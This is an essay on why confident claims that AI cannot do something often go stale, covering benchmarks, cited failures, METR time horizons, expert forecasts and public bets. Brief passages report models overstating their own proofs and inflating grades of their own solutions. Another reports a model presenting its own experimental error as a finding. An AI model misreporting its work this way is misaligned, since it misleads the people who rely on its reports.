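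*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) reports results beginning with a 2016 contest that offered a cash prize for 90% accuracy, about the human level. The best entrants barely beat chance. By 2019 AI systems had reached 90%. Researchers suspected that the systems were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, so they built a larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out questions that simple pattern-matching could solve. People scored 94% on it, and the best systems at the time scored 59% to 74%. In 2022 a language model reached 96.1% with some training for the test, and in 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5% with almost none.

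People can still disagree about whether these scores show that the systems understood the sentences or that the test can be passed without understanding. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's criticisms of WinoGrande's sentence quality and filtering support the second view. But anyone who takes that view has to give up the premise that the task requires understanding. They can still hold that the systems don't understand, but they can no longer use that verdict to predict failure on questions of this kind.

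Karnofsky also describes a more recent bet on the same premise. A technology entrepreneur offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a general-purpose language model to do a task he had designed to test "long-term reasoning" and the ability to truly learn new problems. Someone claimed the money two days later.

### An object on a moving table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will obviously move too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even "GPT-5000".

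GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered questions of this kind easily, though it was not trained purely on text, since it could also interpret images. GPT-3, which was trained only on text, had already scored about 83% on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, where people score about 95%. OpenAI warned that some of those questions might have been in GPT-3's training text, so its true score may be somewhat lower.

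LeCun's mistake was probably about how much text reveals. Few people write that objects move with the table they are on, but many write about spilled drinks, trays and cups on trains, and a model can learn the regularity from such passages. His claim was more defensible if he meant acting in the physical world, because a model that can predict what will happen to a cup may be unable to control a robot arm that has to catch it. In March 2024, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he gave a poor grasp of the physical world as one reason models such as GPT-4 would not lead to superhuman intelligence. That forecast is still unresolved, and it is much harder to check than the one about the table because it doesn't name a task.

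### Chomsky's essay of 2023

On 8 March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the New York Times. They argued that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain, because they don't grasp what could and could not be the case. Most of this was a verdict about understanding, but they also gave an example. "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that John is too stubborn for anyone to reason with. They suggested that a program might well take it to mean that he is too stubborn to talk to other people, by analogy with sentences such as "John ate", where the unstated object is "something".

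Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT within days and reported that it gave the right meaning. Chomsky and his colleagues had written only that a program might get it wrong, and a handful of readers' attempts is not a systematic test. But their essay was about ChatGPT, and trying the example on ChatGPT before publication would have taken a minute.

Chomsky and his colleagues were less guarded about another claim, that these programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", and so learn real languages no more readily than languages no human could learn. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (January 2024). They trained small models of the GPT-2 type on English and on altered versions of it, some with scrambled word order and others with grammatical rules that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English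 more easily. This is evidence against the claim as stated, but the experiment covered one kind of small model and a limited set of invented languages, so it doesn't settle how people learn language.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took the better approach of running experiments. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Above a certain difficulty, the models' accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

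The first replies found faults in the test. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the harder river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also argued that listing every move in the largest Hanoi puzzles would take more text than the models could produce, and that they could write a short program to solve the puzzle instead. Lawsen later said his reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

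In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the tests. Models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed. But they still began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, and the limit on output could not fully explain these failures.

The Hanoi failures are less surprising given the length of the task. A puzzle with *n* discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete all 1,023 correctly only 36% of the time. Most people would also make a mistake in a list that long. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had copies of a small language model solve a 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time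 and took a vote among several answers at each step.

The Apple team found a real limit on what those models could do in one attempt without other software. This limit didn't show that the models' reasoning was an illusion, and it was a poor guide to what someone could do by building a system around a model. The November 2025 success doesn't show that the model could reason its way to the solution either, because the researchers supplied the method.

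### Failure on unfamiliar inputs

There is still good reason to care whether a system understands. A student who has memorised past exam answers may do as well as one who understands the subject until the questions change. Similarly, a system that relies on superficial patterns may do well on a test and then fail on unfamiliar cases. Those cases may matter most to an official deciding whether to let AI control a power station or advise patients.

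Some evidence supports this concern. Bender and Koller describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT, a 2018 language model, did surprisingly well. When researchers added altered versions of the questions so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, BERT's score fell to chance. Karnofsky mentions later models that could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son was. In both cases, someone who suspected that the models lacked a general grasp of the subject would have known where to look for failures.

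The newest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026), which tests models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

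This drop is weaker evidence of shallow learning than it may seem. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴), so occasional random errors could explain much of the drop. And with four tries, the top five models succeeded on every family. The lapses therefore show that nobody should rely on these models to do the tasks every time, but not that the models can't do them.

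Models also fail these questions more often than they fail easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred failures that would look absurd. Bowman had warned about tests built from questions that models get wrong, since with enough searching someone could build one on which even a careful person would score zero. The selection here was much milder, but because of it, a 3% error rate on this exam does not imply the same rate on ordinary work.

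Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* found a more serious weakness in July 2026. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved only 9 of 85 visual problems (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. The problems included counting separate regions in a picture, and GPT-5.5 got none right on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Inconsistency alone can't explain scores that low. The claim that those six models could not do most of these tasks under that test's conditions is well supported, although newer models have come out since.

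Yet Kelly and colleagues also mention recent advances in research mathematics, including AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A system can't copy new results from its training text. AI can therefore do very well on some unfamiliar problems and badly on some easy pictures, and we could not have predicted both from a single yes or no about whether it "understands".

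### What a risk assessor can infer

An assessor can use doubts about understanding to decide what to test. If an expert says that a system doesn't really understand chemistry, the assessor should ask which questions it would get wrong as a result, then try them along with altered versions. If the system fails, the assessor can report the failures as evidence about it without taking a view on whether it understands chemistry. If the expert can't name any such questions, the doubt gives no reason to expect failure. Even if the system does well, a good score on familiar questions doesn't guarantee one on unfamiliar questions.

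Even when a claim that AI lacks some capability is correct, the risk may remain. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that it is a basic mistake to expect large models to become agents with their own motives. They compare the models to markets and bureaucracies but still expect AI to have important effects on society. If they are right, there is less reason to fear that a machine will develop its own ambitions. But the models that broke into real systems during security tests in 2026 did not need such ambitions, because testers had given them a task.

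Which test score matters depends on the risk. On Humanity's First Exam, the top five models solved 100% of question families within four tries. That is the relevant figure for criminal misuse, where one success in several tries may be enough. For a hospital that needs the right answer every time, the relevant figure is about 86%.

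## How does a true report of failure become a false statement about current systems?

A report that a particular system failed a test stays true, however good later systems become. It turns into a false statement when someone repeats it as a fact about current systems. Careless citation often causes this, but it can also happen when everyone quotes the result correctly and the document takes too long to reach its readers.

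### Old results in new papers

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford University showed that reading-comprehension systems were easily misled. They used SQuAD, a standard test in which systems answer questions about short Wikipedia passages, and wrote an algorithm that added a misleading sentence to each passage. In one example, the question asked which quarterback was 38 in a certain Super Bowl, and the added sentence named a different quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl". A system that had originally answered correctly now gave the second quarterback's name.

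Bowman compares the best system in that study with two later systems on the original questions and two sets of altered ones. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

| System | Year | Original questions | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 on the first set and from 50 to 23 on the second, mainly because of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of general text before training for a specific task. Yet in 2020 the linguist Tal Linzen, in an award-winning paper, cited the 2017 result to support the claim that the behaviour of "current deep learning systems" on unfamiliar kinds of input was "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". Bowman found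 similar statements in other highly cited papers.

Linzen's claim had some basis, since misleading sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points on the first altered set compared with the original questions. But a reader who looked up the citation would have found only ReasoNet's older, larger drop of 42 points. Bowman knew of no results for systems newer than 2019, so the size of the problem when he was writing was unclear.

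He also randomly sampled ten papers, all on pretrained models, from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. A similar check of a second conference later that year found a median lag of two years, compared with nearly three years in the first sample. Ten papers is a small sample, and some of the delay is justified, because careful analysis takes time and researchers want to confirm effects others already reported. But newer models such as DeBERTa worked with almost the same code as BERT, so researchers could often have rerun their analysis on a better model with little extra work.

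Someone who reviews such papers will see the newest systems' successes next to older systems' weaknesses, and may wrongly conclude that the successes don't reflect real ability. Researchers also have more reason to update successes than failures, and Bowman notes that they tend to deliberately repeat only the successes with each new generation of models. People can therefore keep citing an old failure because nobody has tried the test again.

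### Tests built from a model's mistakes

Some researchers build difficult tests by having people write questions for a particular model and keeping only the ones it gets wrong. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and gets 9,500 out of 10,000 right. If researchers make a new test from the other 500, the model will score zero on it. A second model that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes will score about 95%, and a close relative of the first model will score near zero. The scores depend on how closely each model's mistakes match the first model's, so they don't show how good the models are.

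Bowman found papers that cited low scores on one such test without mentioning how its makers had chosen the questions. One of these papers concluded that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The test could show that the models sometimes mishandled words such as "not", but not how often they did so in ordinary text. Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper on stochastic parrots cited results from a milder method, which filters out questions that weak models find easy. Bowman points out that this method can still distort the score by an arbitrary amount, although it doesn't force the score to zero.

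Tests of this kind are useful for finding weaknesses, and developers can train later models on what they find. They may also be the right tests when people will deliberately look for mistakes. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud should care whether criminals can find messages that fool it, even if those messages are rare. But the score should not be read as an estimate of ordinary performance.

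### A rule for reporting failure

Under Bowman's rule of thumb, a report of failure should say what kind of model failed, how it compared with the best available, and whether the test was meant to trick it. In 2020, a writer following this rule might have described the 2017 result like this: "The best system of 2017 lost 42 points, and a system from 2019 lost 20, when researchers added sentences meant to mislead them." Unlike "current systems are unpredictable", this shows how large the problem was and which way it was changing.

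A weakness of the rule is that the comparison with the best models goes out of date. A model can be the best available when a paper appears and well behind six months later, while the paper still describes it as state of the art. Including a date would help, but only if later writers copy it.

### From failed olympiad proofs to research mathematics

*Proof or Bluff?*, the March 2025 study of olympiad proofs, met nearly every requirement of the rule. Petrov and colleagues named their six models, which were among the strongest then available, and used problems written to test talented students rather than to trick a machine. They ran the tests within hours of the problems' release, so the solutions could not have been in the training data. Each model tried each of the six problems four times. Four experienced olympiad mathematicians graded the solutions, with two graders for each one.

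The best model, DeepSeek's R1, averaged 2 points out of 42. None of the 144 solutions earned full marks. The models consistently claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. When asked to grade the solutions, two of the models inflated the scores by a factor of up to 20.

The findings were sound for the six large language models and six contest problems tested, but the paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that the results suggest "current LLMs are inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks". In the same week, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25% on the same problems. The team added this result to a revised version of the paper, but anyone who kept quoting the first version would have put the best model's score at less than a fifth of the true figure.

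In April Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, published a post about the study headlined "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated". The headline was fair at the time, since models that score 5% or even 25% have not mastered olympiad proofs. But by late July OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who still repeated the headline as a description of the best systems would have been wrong, less than four months after the study came out.

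Those two systems were unreleased, and there was some evidence that the models people could use were still poor at proofs. The group behind the March study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the July problems, and it earned about 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal. Two other researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, then had the same model check and correct its own proofs repeatedly. They reported that it solved five of the six problems, at first with brief hints on two of them. Much of the apparent limit therefore came from how people were using the model.

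In 2026 AI systems moved on to unsolved problems in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning" (The Decoder, May 2026). On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounts in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. It implies that the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, has no efficient general formula using only addition and multiplication. The same month, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since used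 Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The claim that language models are inadequate for rigorous mathematics is therefore out of date, although it is still true of the six models from March 2025. The new proofs don't show how often such systems fail, because companies announce successes and seldom publish failed attempts. The March study also warned that people could not trust a model's mathematics without careful human checking. Proof-checking software has removed much of that difficulty, since it tests every step, so the model's confidence no longer matters.

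In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review about the summer's announcements, Gebru and Bender argue that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked. They may be right about some of the results. But a correct proof that combines familiar ideas is still rigorous mathematics, so a lack of novelty would not make the broader claim from 2025 true.

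### What a delay does to a result

How far an old result misleads people depends partly on how fast systems are improving. A measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, allows a rough calculation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, with task length measured by how long a human expert needs.

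If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, a report that relies on tests *L* months old understates the current horizon by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. Suppose researchers take five months to publish a test result, an official review cites it five months later, and a minister reads the review four months after that. The test is then 14 months old, and with a doubling time of seven months, the horizon has doubled twice. If the paper correctly said that the best system could do one-hour tasks half the time, the best system can now do four-hour tasks half the time.

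The length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months on average from 2019, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 METR paper that introduced the measure. The paper noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's findings with longer and more open-ended tasks. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, task length grows almost 15-fold during a 14-month delay.

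| Age of the tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 15 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 102 times |

The last figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that the fastest rate lasted for two years. Small errors in the doubling time also matter more as the delay grows. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month doubling time, the factor for a 14-month delay is between about 12 and 20.

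The horizons are much less certain than their rate of growth. In the same reanalysis, a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, and warned that estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable.

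A system with a time horizon four times as long is not necessarily four times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A report that went out of date during the first increase would have missed less real progress than the longer horizon suggests.

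The largest limitation is that METR's tasks have mostly involved software, machine learning and cyber security, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people who set the baseline times were skilled but new to the project, so they probably took longer than an experienced employee would. Systems have done worse on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

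Progress on companies' everyday work also looks slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at a success rate of 80%, were 33 times as long as internal figures from OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from Google. Naam inferred the METR horizons from a different index of benchmark scores, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Even so, a two-year-old statement that AI cannot manage a research project may be much more likely to still be true than one that it cannot complete a well-defined programming task.

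### From a test to an official report

James Lighthill's 1972 survey of British AI research, which was meant to guide funding, drew partly on a trial that was already ten years old. The survey relied on the American translation committee's 1966 report, which had used Georgetown University's disappointing 1962 trial. The conclusion happened to still be correct, but Lighthill offered no new test.

Recent examples are harder to document. The NCSC's published 2024 and 2025 assessments don't list the studies behind their judgements, so outsiders can't tell which failed tests, if any, led the NCSC to write that skilled attackers would need to remain in the loop.

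Evidence of progress can go out of date just as quickly. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, according to Cotra, and by early March its estimate for the leading model was about 12 hours. The International AI Safety Report of that year used only evidence from before December 2025, so an official who relied on it that spring would not have learned of the increase from it.

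## How often are confident denials wrong?

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure, because nobody has collected a fair sample of confident denials. The best substitutes are surveys and forecasting tournaments in which people predicted a fixed list of AI achievements in advance. In those from 2021 and 2022, both AI experts and skilled forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress on digital tasks, sometimes by many years. Older forecasts were wrong in both directions, and promises about machines that work in the physical world have often been too optimistic.

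### The selection problem

Denials that AI systems later proved wrong, such as Dreyfus's on chess or LeCun's on the moving table, are easy to list because people remember them. When a denial holds, there is usually no news to report, and people forget that anyone made it.

The failure rate of confident denials can look much higher than it is if writers remember the wrong ones more often than the correct ones. Suppose experts make 1,000 confident denials and 100 turn out to be wrong, a failure rate of 10%. If writers later recall half of the wrong denials but only one in fifty of the correct ones, their list will have 50 wrong denials and 18 correct ones, an apparent failure rate of about 74%.

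Lists of failed promises have the same problem. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers were too optimistic in the 1950s and 1960s, but that people often exaggerate the best-known examples. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one basic error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also examined a collection of past AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from the field's founders, a close-knit circle of futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

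A fair sample would have to consist of claims chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, including claims that nobody discussed again. Each claim would need a clear task, a date and a probability, and somebody other than the forecaster should judge the result. Ideally the tasks would resemble those in official documents, whereas the existing surveys mostly cover games, exams and benchmarks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has done something similar, but only for his own views, so we can't use his record to estimate how often other people are wrong. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, including many things he thought would not happen before a given year, and he has scored them annually.

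The measured error rate also depends on when the claims are scored. A claim that AI will not do something by 2029 can be proved wrong at any time before then, but it can't be proved right until 2029. Counting only the settled claims in 2026 will therefore overstate how often such claims are wrong.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts to estimate the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, published by the writer Scott Alexander in June 2023, compared their median answers with what had happened. AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast and was late on six others. The early ones included writing simple Python programs and giving good answers to open-ended questions. The late ones included folding laundry, handling telephone banking and beating the best players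 of the video game Angry Birds.

By the dates in Alexander's table, the experts expected AI to reach eleven milestones by 2023. It had reached eleven by then, but only five were ones they had expected. They judged the overall pace well but were much less accurate about which tasks AI would do first. By Alexander's count, only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside their 90% confidence intervals.

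Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with about 740 experts, most of them new. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came late. Eight were so early that the experts had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast was 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

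The count of nine to nothing is less one-sided than it looks, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander scored it in 2023. The eight extreme misses are better evidence. If the experts' probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived that early. But most of these misses came from one product, so they are closer to one large error than to eight separate ones.

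Alexander suspected that many of the experts were giving whatever number of years sounded reasonable. The two surveys were six years apart, but the typical forecast date moved only three years later. Forecasts also depended heavily on how a question was worded. In 2016 the median expert expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but did not expect them to be able to do the same in every occupation until 2138.

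The forecasts about mathematics were much too cautious. In 2016, the experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 arguably met that standard, forty years before the first date and eleven before the second. The experts did respond to evidence, however. When Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

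### Benchmark forecasts and an olympiad medal

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt paid for a public forecasting contest. Its combined forecast was that the best AI system would score about 13% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. A Google model scored about 50% that month, close to what the contest had forecast for 2025. According to Karnofsky, the result was far outside even the boldest predictions. The benchmark's creators had expected AI to need new breakthroughs to reach human level, but developers reached it with fairly small changes to how they trained and used language models.

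Some of the contest's forecasts underestimated progress, but progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate interference. That test measures reliability against an adversary, whereas MATH measures how many problems a system can solve.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

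The superforecasters' figure counts as a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, and one surprise at those odds doesn't prove they judged badly. But both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks, and biologists made a similar mistake about a virology test. These misses aren't independent, because they all reflect unexpectedly fast progress in language models, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation for all of them.

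The domain experts gave the actual olympiad outcome almost four times as much probability as the other group did. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. An official who wants a forecast about AI should therefore probably ask people who know the field, but shouldn't assume they will be right.

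### Public bets

Some sceptics have bet money on their denials. In early 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on his economics exam, Bryan Caplan of George Mason University bet that no AI would reliably get an A before 2029. Karnofsky records that Caplan conceded three months later. GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class.

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a language model to solve a reasoning task he thought was beyond such models. The model had to rewrite strings of symbols according to a few simple rules and get at least 90% of random examples right. Someone won the prize within two days by writing a better prompt. Taelin had tried models himself, so his mistake was partly a failure to find a prompt that worked.

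Karnofsky chose these examples to illustrate fast progress, so we can't use them to estimate how often sceptics lose. One of the best-known bets on AI is still running. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Kapor can't win until then, whereas Caplan and Taelin could lose as soon as an AI met their terms.

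### Narayanan and Kapoor on forecasting and persuasion

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, and that trained people may already be close to the best anyone can do. They said they were describing what they saw as the median outcome and had not tried to quantify probabilities.

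The forecasting website Metaculus has run a series of tournaments that can test the part about forecasting. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
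| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the professionals were far ahead. By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so either team might have been better. Wilson (2026) reports an even smaller gap in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (p = 0.935). The best individual performers are still people. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

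Other evidence suggests a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected that the institute was comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus tournaments don't have this weakness, because the people and the bots compete in the same season.

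The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but in about a year the bots went from clearly worse than trained people to roughly equal. The prediction would fail if they became clearly better. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the role of chance, the bots should stop improving at around the human level. Two seasons of close results are too few to show whether that is happening. The tournaments cover business, sport and science as well as geopolitics, so they test the prediction only approximately.

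The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen's estimate now looks much better. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says this was probably true at the time but that the models are now close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the subject, but the Metaculus scores support his claim.

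Simple extrapolation was more accurate than Silver. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated from scores up to late 2025 and projected that AI would match superforecasters in June 2026 on questions drawn from data series, in August on questions from prediction markets, and in November overall. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May, and in July one system ranked above them on the market questions. By then the institute thought AI had probably matched superforecasters overall.

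The institute also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in results published in February 2026, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, and that superforecasters were the most optimistic group on this question. The tie came only five months after those results were published, though a tie doesn't settle the forecast.

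Overclaims about forecasting have also been common. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* claimed that its bot beat human forecasters, based on a test using 177 events that had already been resolved. Such tests are prone to leaks because the bot may read an article containing information from after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which summarises Metaculus's analyses, gives this as a reason to distrust such claims. In the live tournament that quarter, professional forecasters clearly beat the bots.

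In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI now forecasts better than the best people. He met a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. Alexander believes the founders he met, but this evidence has a selection problem, since people whose bots lost money have little reason to advertise it.

The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people (0.02 standard deviations). But the model, the subject and whether there was a conversation together explained about 82% of the variation between studies, so an average near zero doesn't mean that AI never has an advantage.

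Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. People took a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them recommended answers. Claude was more persuasive, even when it recommended wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money. The result does not refute the prediction, because the human persuaders were paid but not trained.

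### A denial about present-day work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by Epoch AI, contains one of the best-supported recent findings about what AI can't do. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the available marks, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

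*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round that shows why a fairly high mark can still mean failure. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager would have had to notice the mistake and have the experiment rerun.

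AI could do some of Epoch's work, despite the finding of "no model on any task." Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task once AI can do it, the remaining list will always consist of tasks AI can't do. The best average also rose quickly, from 65% in October to about 82% in November, although three weeks is too short to establish a trend.

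### Promises that failed

In the 1960s, the people who overestimated AI were often its leading researchers. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for a machine far more intelligent than any person to around 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In the 1972 survey that Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% of respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and another 32% expected them in twenty to fifty. No machine had clearly met that description by 2022, so about three in five had been too optimistic.

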